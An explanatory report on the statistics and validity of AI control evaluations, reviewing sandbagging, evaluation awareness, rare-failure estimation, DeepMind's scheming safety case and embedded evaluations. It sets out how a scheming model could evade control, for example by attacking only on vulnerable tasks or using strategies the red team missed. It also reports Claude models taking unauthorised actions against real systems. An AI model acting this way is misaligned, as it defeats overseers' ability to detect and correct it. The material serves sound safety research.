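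Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successful attempts, so it needs no demonstrations but works only if the model makes some successful attempts. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), models trained to resist reinforcement learning did so, but supervised training on correct examples restored the ability it had failed to elicit. In one case the examples came from a smaller model, which is encouraging because a developer may be able to trust a smaller model more. Supervised training is also the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

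All of this evidence comes from models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to elicit from a model locked with a password than from one that holds back for goals of its own. They also used tests with clear right answers, whereas a control evaluation may involve long tasks where nobody knows what full effort would look like. The results justify training the adversary before relying on its score, but they don't show that the training would work on a real schemer.

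### How often models recognise a test

To hold back in tests but not in deployment, a model has to tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing twelve models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from, choosing the questions that brought out the model's best performance.

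The reported AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

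The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Unprompted remarks give a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

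A model that notices it is being tested does not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Evaluation awareness affects control evaluations differently from other safety tests. When a red team tells a model to attack, the instruction makes it fairly obvious that the model is being tested. Making the test more realistic therefore does little to stop the model from holding back, and the developer has to rely on training to do that. Realism matters more for the parts of the system that should behave as usual, such as a trusted model that reviews the attacker's work. If the reviewer recognises the test and becomes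 more careful, the safeguards will look better than they are.

### The strategies nobody tried

Even a model that tries its hardest can only carry out the strategies that the red team gives it or that it comes up with itself. A developer can allow for the rest by splitting the risk in two:

total risk = (1 − q) × m + q × f

Here m is the risk that the red team measured, q is the chance that a scheming model would choose a strategy the red team missed, and f is how often the safeguards would fail against such a strategy. Suppose that m is 1%, q is 10% and f is 50%. Leaving sampling error aside, the total risk is

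0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009 + 0.05 = 5.9%.

That is almost six times the measured risk, and about 85% of it comes from strategies the test never covered. It also falls within the 5% to 20% range that Redwood Research suggested for a deployment whose control evaluation gave a figure below 1%.

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| The measured risk falls to zero | 5.0% |
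| The chance of a missed strategy falls to 5% | 3.5% |
| The safeguards fail only 5% of the time against missed strategies | 1.4% |
| The model always chooses a missed strategy | 50% |

A developer who fixes the attacks that the red team found in this evaluation can lower the risk by at most 0.9 percentage points. Halving the chance that the red team missed a strategy would lower it by almost 2.5 points. The biggest improvement comes from safeguards that work without knowing the strategy in advance, such as a hard limit on how much data can leave the building.

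The last row matters because a schemer wouldn't choose its strategy at random. If it knew where the red team had looked, it would deliberately look elsewhere, and if it found a missed strategy, the risk would be 50%. A q of 10% makes sense as the developer's estimate of how likely the model is to find and use something that the red team didn't, rather than as the chance of a random event.

One way to estimate q is to plant flaws and count how many the red team misses. If it misses one in ten, 10% is a reasonable first guess. That guess is probably too low, because nobody can plant a flaw that nobody has thought of, and a red team is likely to miss those flaws too.

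## How small a risk can a test of feasible size rule out?

Even a red team that overlooked no strategy could run only a limited number of trials. If none ends in harm, the true rate of harm may be zero, or just too low to show up in a test of that size. Simple statistics gives an upper limit on the rate, but that limit is often too high to be reassuring for a long deployment.

### The rule of three

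Suppose each trial independently causes harm with probability p. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper limit, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean trials is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

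Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, since the formula accounts only for the number of patients.

In an evaluation by Schoen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme never misgraded work in 2,800 runs (cited in Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). By the rule of three, its misgrading rate under those conditions was probably below 0.11%, or about one in 930.

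The numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7 if one trial ends in harm, 6.3 if two do and 7.8 if three do. If a red team's strategy works in 3 of 300 trials, the measured risk is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6% (7.8/300).

### From one attempt to a whole deployment

A deployed model may be able to make many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A test of 300 trials with no successes can barely rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, a model that made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 99.996%.

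For the total risk over 1,000 attempts to be 1%, the risk per attempt must be about 0.00001. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 298,000 clean trials (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001005)).

| Acceptable total risk over 1,000 attempts | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 4,300 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 28,000 |
| 1% | 0.001% | 298,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3 million |

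The figures in the last column grow in proportion to the number of attempts the model might make during deployment. To rule out a total risk above 1%, the developer needs about 298 clean trials for each of those attempts. A test with only one trial per attempt would leave an upper limit of 95% on the total risk, which is hardly better than no test.

A failure rate of 0.00001 means that 99.999% of runs go well, which engineers call five-nines reliability. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that estimating such rare failures precisely takes too many model runs to be practical. The safeguards in a control evaluation may also include human reviewers. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of 298,000 trials, the reviewing would take almost 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

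### When a failed attempt can end the deployment

That calculation assumes that a model can keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of tasks. The risk is much lower if safeguards catch some of the failed attempts.

Say that each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets caught with probability c, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. A catch ends the deployment. Let P be the chance that a success comes before a catch, if the model may make as many attempts as it likes. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the model is back where it started:

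P = s + (1 − s − c) × P

Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + c)

If s is 1% and c is 50%, the model wins with probability 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. If c is 9%, it wins with probability 0.01/0.10, or 10%. With no detection, it would be certain to win eventually.

Detection also makes the test much shorter. Trials in which the attack fails unnoticed don't affect the ratio of s to c, so the developer can set them aside and apply the rule of three to the rest. If the safeguards catch the red team 299 times and no attack succeeds, the upper limit on P is 1%. Reaching that limit takes about 600 trials if the safeguards catch half of all attempts and about 3,300 if they catch 9%, compared with 298,000 without detection.

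The formula also implies that the most dangerous attack isn't always the one that succeeds most often. In an invented example, a bold attack succeeds 5% of the time and gets caught 90% of the time, which gives the model a 5.3% chance of winning. A quiet attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time and gets caught 0.5% of the time gives it a 16.7% chance, if it has time for enough attempts. A red team that ranked attacks by their success in a single attempt would choose the wrong one. Quiet attacks also take the most trials to test, since 299 catches at a rate of 0.5% would require about 60,000 trials.

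All of this assumes that the developer stops using a model after catching it scheming. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers a developer who keeps using a model known to be scheming, with much the same safeguards, and learns from the attempts it catches. Its author suspects this would lead to only "1-5x more risk" than the developer had already run. If that means adding one to five times the original risk, a risk of 2% would grow to between 4% and 12%.

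The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that s and c stay the same. A model that learned from each unnoticed failure would have a higher chance of success than s/(s + c).

### How much evidence a clean result carries

We can also judge a test by how far its result should change somebody's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a system has a given harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. The paper is mainly about tests that send a model a fixed set of prompts, but its calculation applies to any series of independent trials.

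The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

(0.99 / 0.995)^n

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 138 clean trials, the ratio is just under a half, so someone who began with even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 33%. With 458, the ratio is just under a tenth and the probability falls to about 9%.

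| Clean trials | What they establish about a harm rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 138 | The odds of 1% against 0.5% fall by a factor of two |
| 299 | A system with a rate of 1% would pass less than 5% of the time |
| 458 | The odds of 1% against 0.5% fall by a factor of ten |
| 915 | The odds of 1% against 0.5% fall by a factor of 100 |

These figures are correct, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 299 again comes from the rule of three and does not depend on the alternative rate of 0.5%.

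The drop in the odds that a regulator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks that deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

For rare harms, the required number of trials eventually exceeds any budget. If a developer can afford 100,000 trials, the lowest harm rate at which a clean result would still halve the odds is about

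ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000014

At lower rates, 100,000 clean trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two. The 0.00001 rate our 1,000-attempt deployment required is below this boundary.

Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, which is a little strong, since the boundary depends on several choices. One is the budget of 100,000, which is an assumption about what is feasible. Another is the alternative hypothesis. If the developer instead compared the suspected rate with a rate of zero, the boundary would halve to about 0.000007. But no reasonable choice would make a few hundred trials informative about a one-in-100,000 risk.

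Kaur also reports that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because we would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. For a catastrophe that must not happen even once, a developer would have little interest in choosing between those two rates.

### Why a good red team needs fewer trials

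A fixed set of prompts is an inefficient way to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, because both pass nearly every trial. A procedure that usually makes an unsafe system fail, but rarely a safe one, can tell them apart in far fewer trials.

In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that elicits no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Two such campaigns divide the odds by 81. If the unsafe system had a harm rate of 0.1% and the safe one 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to divide the odds by nine.

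A high success rate against unsafe systems isn't enough, however. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe systems, one failure would divide the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5. If it succeeded against 90% of safe systems, a failure would be no evidence, because safe and unsafe systems would be equally likely to produce one.

In a control evaluation, the developer could estimate the first of these rates by planting weaknesses in copies of the safeguards. Suppose the red team breaks nine in ten weakened copies and one in ten sound ones. If the developer gave the real safeguards a 20% chance of having such a weakness, one failed campaign would lower that to about 2.7%, and a second to about 0.3%. This method estimates the chance that a weakness of the planted kind is present, whereas the rule of three puts an upper bound on how often an attack would succeed.

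Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many things the red team tries during it. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, the probes are not independent. Kaur considers counting them as separate trials the most likely misuse of the method. A second campaign would count only if a different person started from the beginning without seeing the first person's notes.

### What breaks the formulas

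Trials in a real test are often similar to one another. A developer may generate 300 tasks from twelve templates, with 25 tasks each, and a safeguard that works on one task from a template will probably work on the others. Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between trials in the same group. With m = 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur describes this correction as a first approximation. In the extreme case, where all the tasks from a template have the same outcome, the developer has only twelve trials and the limit is about 22%.

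Developers don't always publish enough data to make the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't tell from this how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to somebody using the model.

If a model recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout, the trial outcomes may be almost perfectly correlated, so that 100,000 trials measure the result of a single decision. A control evaluation avoids some of this problem because the red team decides to attack, but the same red team is behind every trial, so any strategy it missed goes untested in all of them.

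Picking the most successful of several attacks causes a different error: it tends to make the estimate too high, which is safer than too low. If twenty attacks each succeed 1% of the time and each gets 100 trials, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times and so appear at least three times as effective as it is. The developer can get a fair estimate for the chosen attack by running it again on new tasks, but a better attack may have done badly by chance in the first round. An attack with a true success rate of 2% has a 13% chance of failing in all 100 trials.

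The same kind of selection is dangerous when it favours the safeguards. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of its safeguards, each of which would let an attack through 2% of the time, and gives each version 100 trials. The chance that at least one version stops all 100 attacks is about 94%. If the developer then deploys that version and applies the rule of three to its clean result, the resulting limit no longer has 95% confidence. Here too, the solution is to run new trials on the chosen version.

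The adversary's choice of when to act is harder to allow for. Suppose that on one task in ten, an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the safeguards never catch a failed attack. On the rest, attacks never succeed and the safeguards catch 56% of them. Averaged over all tasks, s is 1% and c is about 50%, so the detection formula gives a risk of 2%. But a model that could recognise the vulnerable tasks would attack only on those. In a deployment of 1,000 tasks it would get about 100 of them, and its chance of succeeding at least once would be more than 99.99%.

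The error in this example arises because the test measured the average task, while the model chose to attack on tasks that weren't average. It doesn't come from a shortage of trials or from unrepresentative tasks. To fix it, the developer must let the red team choose when to attack too, and must calculate s and c from the attempts the red team chose to make.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

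Several groups have looked for ways to estimate low failure rates without running hundreds of thousands of trials. Most of their work concerns harmful answers from language models, which can be very rare for any one request but common across many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

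Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each has this weight, the estimated rate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones, leaving an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

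In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a less safe version of itself. They measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common and extend the trend to the original model. If the rate were 10%, 1% and 0.1% at three evenly spaced blends, they would predict 0.01% at the next. They used this method to predict which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs, and matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs.

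Both methods can miss failures that the less safe model doesn't share. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the only insult the less safe version uses is "numbskull", the extrapolation will put the rate of insults at one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

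Reichherzer and colleagues found much the same problem in an experiment. They trained models to write secure code, then estimated how often the models still wrote insecure code. Their method reverses the effect of the training until failures are common, then extrapolates from one set of about 1,000 checked samples. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by brute force, at rates down to about 0.00001. On one task, where the amplified model did not reproduce the original model's failures, this method was within about 30% of the measured rate, while both versions of importance sampling gave estimates more than 60 times too low. Their method also made large errors, including one estimate eight times too low. The evidence comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code.

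A second group of methods deals with rare inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries. On the scale the paper uses, the highest risks roughly follow a straight line as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour one time in 10^4, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so one time in 10^3. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.7 at 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about one time in 49.

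When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The researchers assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that nobody adapts their queries to the model.

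Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They show that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test set lacks a rare and risky kind of input. To make the forecast more accurate, they train the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60.

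In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only in very small models. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-131,000 event, for example, is about as rare as seventeen heads in a row, and estimating a probability near one half takes few samples. Some older methods estimated the probability as exactly zero because their search never found a failure. The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. When the penalty was severe, a method that tended to overestimate did best. A developer worried about catastrophes would probably rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

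These methods could help a control evaluation estimate how often a known attack succeeds with fewer test runs. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to any test with a pass or fail result, including whether an automated red team finds a harmful answer. A developer might similarly weaken its safeguards in steps, measure how often the red team succeeds at each step, and extrapolate to the success rate at full strength. But the attacks that beat weak safeguards may differ from those that could beat strong ones, and a scheming model could wait to attack until it meets a situation that none of the weakened tests contained.

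## Do the test tasks stand for real deployments?

Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of risk, but only for the kind of work in the test. A developer who runs 300,000 trials on unrepresentative tasks still won't know the risk of the real deployment. A test can differ from real use in three ways: the real tasks may differ from the test tasks, the model may cause a harm that nobody listed, and conditions may change after the test.

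### Tasks, harms and conditions

An exam has content validity if its questions represent the whole subject it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam that covers only arithmetic lacks it, because a pupil could get full marks without knowing any algebra. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies this idea to red-teaming. It recommends a written specification that lists the categories of attack, a minimum number of items for each, a target spread of difficulty and the scoring rules. Without such a specification, nobody can tell what fraction of the possible attacks the test covered.

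For a fixed amount of work, testing more kinds of attack means testing each kind less thoroughly. With fifty hours, a developer could ask fifty people to spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks, or ask five experts to spend ten hours each on a single category. The experts will find harder attacks in their category but learn nothing about the others. A scheming model would choose the category itself, so a control evaluation that tests only one category, however thoroughly, is a poor measure of the overall risk.

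Even a small omission from the test can matter. If 2% of the real tasks are of a kind the test left out, the developer has no evidence about those tasks and has to assume the worst. An upper bound of 1% on the average risk per task then rises to almost 3%, and the risk is higher still if the model can pick out those tasks.

The second gap is that the red team in a control evaluation attempts only the harms that the developer has named. More tests of those harms would not show whether the safeguards catch others, just as more fire tests would not reveal that an ordinary smoke alarm does not detect carbon monoxide.

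The third gap is often a distribution shift, a change in the mix of situations that a system meets. Somebody who passes a driving test on dry roads in July may drive badly on ice in January, even though the test was a fair sample of July's roads. For an AI system, the average risk is the sum, over all kinds of task, of each kind's share of the work times the risk on that kind. Say that an agent writes code and also administers servers, and that an attack would succeed on 0.2% of the coding tasks and 3% of the server tasks (these figures are invented). If servers make up 20% of the test, the average is

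0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.76%.

If the company later increases server work to 60% of the agent's tasks, the average rises to 1.88%, even though the model and the safeguards haven't changed. A developer can work this out in advance only if it recorded the two results separately.

Testers can narrow the first and third gaps by copying the real system closely. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises them to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory, including past interactions that might influence its behaviour. *Simulated Control Evals* (2026) treats purpose-built test settings as only indirect evidence about a real deployment. It reports that, for one deployment, simulated attacks based on the deployment's own tasks predicted its results better than attacks actually carried out in a separate setting.

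### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming if the company used it internally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who examined the case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two steps:

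1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, using them, and looking for more.

For the first step, DeepMind relied mostly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do the same. For the second step, DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The argument therefore concerns whether the model can scheme, while a control evaluation assumes that it can.

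An argument of this form looks robust if severe harm requires both abilities, because the model then has to lack only one of them. A developer might see a 5% chance that its model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is 0.5% if the two are independent, and at most 5% if they are correlated, which is more plausible for abilities that both improve as models become more capable. But if there is a 10% chance that severe harm doesn't require both abilities, the argument doesn't cover that 10%, however badly the model does on the tests.

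### The outside review

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt some part of the case, and the case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They also write counter-cases, which argue that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create the method, and DeepMind had not written its case to follow it, so it is unsurprising that the case broke many of the method's rules. Those violations matter less than the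 objections to the case's substance.

Several of the reviewers' objections concern what the case was meant to cover. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The paper also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Its headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. This omitted the words "by scheming", so it appeared to include harms that the argument never addressed. DeepMind's wider safety framework considers misuse, AI research and misalignment separately, which leaves out combinations such as a malicious user misusing a misaligned model.

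The reviewers then challenged the first step with two historical cases. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems worldwide and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one harmful change reached an important system without exceptional stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

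These examples seriously weaken the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind needed for its analogy. They are less conclusive about scheming, because both were accidents and a schemer, unlike someone who makes a mistake, has to conceal its aims at least until it acts. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that a single accepted change can do damage on that scale, so a model in the right position might need much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

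In the second step, nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic awareness would fail each test half the time, and a model without it would always fail. Eleven independent failures would divide the odds that the model is aware by 2,048, but three would divide them by only eight. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought that only two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others counted weakly against it.

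DeepMind had also tested mainly the language model by itself. The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment in which the language model was only one of eleven components, which also included memory, tools, permissions, monitoring and human reviewers. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. For instance, the model might read notes from earlier sessions and learn things about its situation that it would never have found out in a single session.

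To weigh the results, the reviewers considered how much more likely each would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers, because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show stealth or awareness on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in ways that would matter in real use.

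They also doubted that any set of behavioural tests could have been enough. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and they know of no way to do this with black-box testing alone. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as analysis of the design and audits of how the company handles changes.

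The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for listing many weaknesses itself, including possible sandbagging and the small number of people in its human comparison. They considered the remaining problems typical of the field.

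### Which objections apply to control evaluations?

A control evaluation avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the model being incapable of scheming.

| Objection to DeepMind's case | Does it apply to a control evaluation? |
|---|---|
| Severe harm may not require both stealth and awareness | No, because the red team may cause the harm in any way its powers allow |
| The model may have had the ability and chosen not to use it | Partly, because the red team supplies the intention but the model may still hold back |
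| Nobody showed that human oversight would work | Partly, because the test measures oversight, but only under test conditions |
| The harm and the deployment are poorly defined | Yes |
| The tasks are too few, too similar or unlike real work | Yes |
| Tests alone cannot show a very low failure rate | Yes |
| The result may expire when the system changes | Yes, and the safeguards may change as well as the model |
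| Nobody examined how the company manages its systems | Yes |

The first row describes a real advantage. A red team in CrowdStrike's position could have tried to get a damaging update released without anyone first deciding how much stealth that would take. But the advantage exists only if the developer has put such an outcome on its list and given the red team access to the system that releases updates. If the test environment lacks that system, the evaluation will miss the danger, as DeepMind's tests would have.

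A control evaluation can only partly reproduce human oversight. DeepMind assumed that people overseeing an AI system would do as well as people overseeing employees. Reviewers of its work replied that AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once. A control evaluation can measure how often overseers catch an attack, which is much better than assuming it. But it may use fresh overseers for a week, while the real ones will see thousands of harmless cases over a year and come to trust the system.

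The two kinds of argument also overlap more than their names suggest. The reviewers noted that DeepMind called its case an inability argument but relied on human oversight to explain why a model would need so much stealth. If the oversight is weak, a model with little stealth could cause the harm even if it failed DeepMind's stealth tests. A control evaluation could have directly tested how well the oversight worked.

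### Risks before and after the test

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a September post by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. First, they come too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for instance, interfere with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a test of the final model reveals little about whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to a warning. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

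Internal use can also be riskier than public use. According to Apollo Research, models used inside a company may have wider permissions to change code and access internal resources, and staff may start using them before anyone has fully assessed them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

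Even a perfect control evaluation could come after more than half of the risk has passed if it is run on the day of release. Suppose a model works inside the company for 13 weeks before its release and then serves the public for 39 weeks. If its wider permissions inside the company make each internal week four times as risky as a public week, the internal period accounts for 52 of 91 units of risk, or about 57%. The factor of four is invented, and it might be below one for a company with strict internal safeguards.

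Testing a model during training may also reveal more about its intentions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a schemer can escape detection in the final version only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers don't understand its reasoning. A model partway through training might not yet meet both conditions, so a bad tendency might be visible then but hidden later. The post describes its case as likely but very uncertain, since nobody has seen a schemer emerge in ordinary training. Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

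Control evaluations don't depend on this part of the argument, but running them too late is just as much of a problem. The developer has to test its internal safeguards before its staff start using the model, and with the permissions those staff will give it. Safeguards built for a public product may not exist yet.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that the developer would notice if the model reasoned about it. Tests before release mainly address the second claim. Outsiders need access to the company's training data and internal records to check the others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*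 (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI signed four such arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed this one but pointed out that it falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Conditions keep changing after release too. UK AISI suggests testing again after significant changes to a system, such as new tools, further training for a special purpose or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also suggests retesting after advances elsewhere that let users get more out of an existing model. A developer that adds web search to an agent may therefore have to repeat a control evaluation even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

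DeepMind proposed that its safety case should also cover immediate successors of the tested model for four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable. The case relied on the model lacking two abilities, and its developers were working to increase one of them, situational awareness, because it makes a model more useful. A control evaluation can also become outdated as things change. The developer should decide in advance which changes would invalidate the result, because it will be tempted to call each change minor once a release depends on the result still being valid.

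### When a model takes a real environment for a simulation

All of this assumes that everyone can tell the test from the deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which that assumption failed. Its Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises and had been told that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they took unauthorised actions against real systems. As is usual in such exercises, the models were running without some of the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The testers thought they were running a simulation, but in effect they had deployed the models with less protection than normal.

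Anthropic at first described these as mainly operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. On closer study, it concluded that some of the models had reasoned in a biased way. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its record and made the signs of a real environment clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

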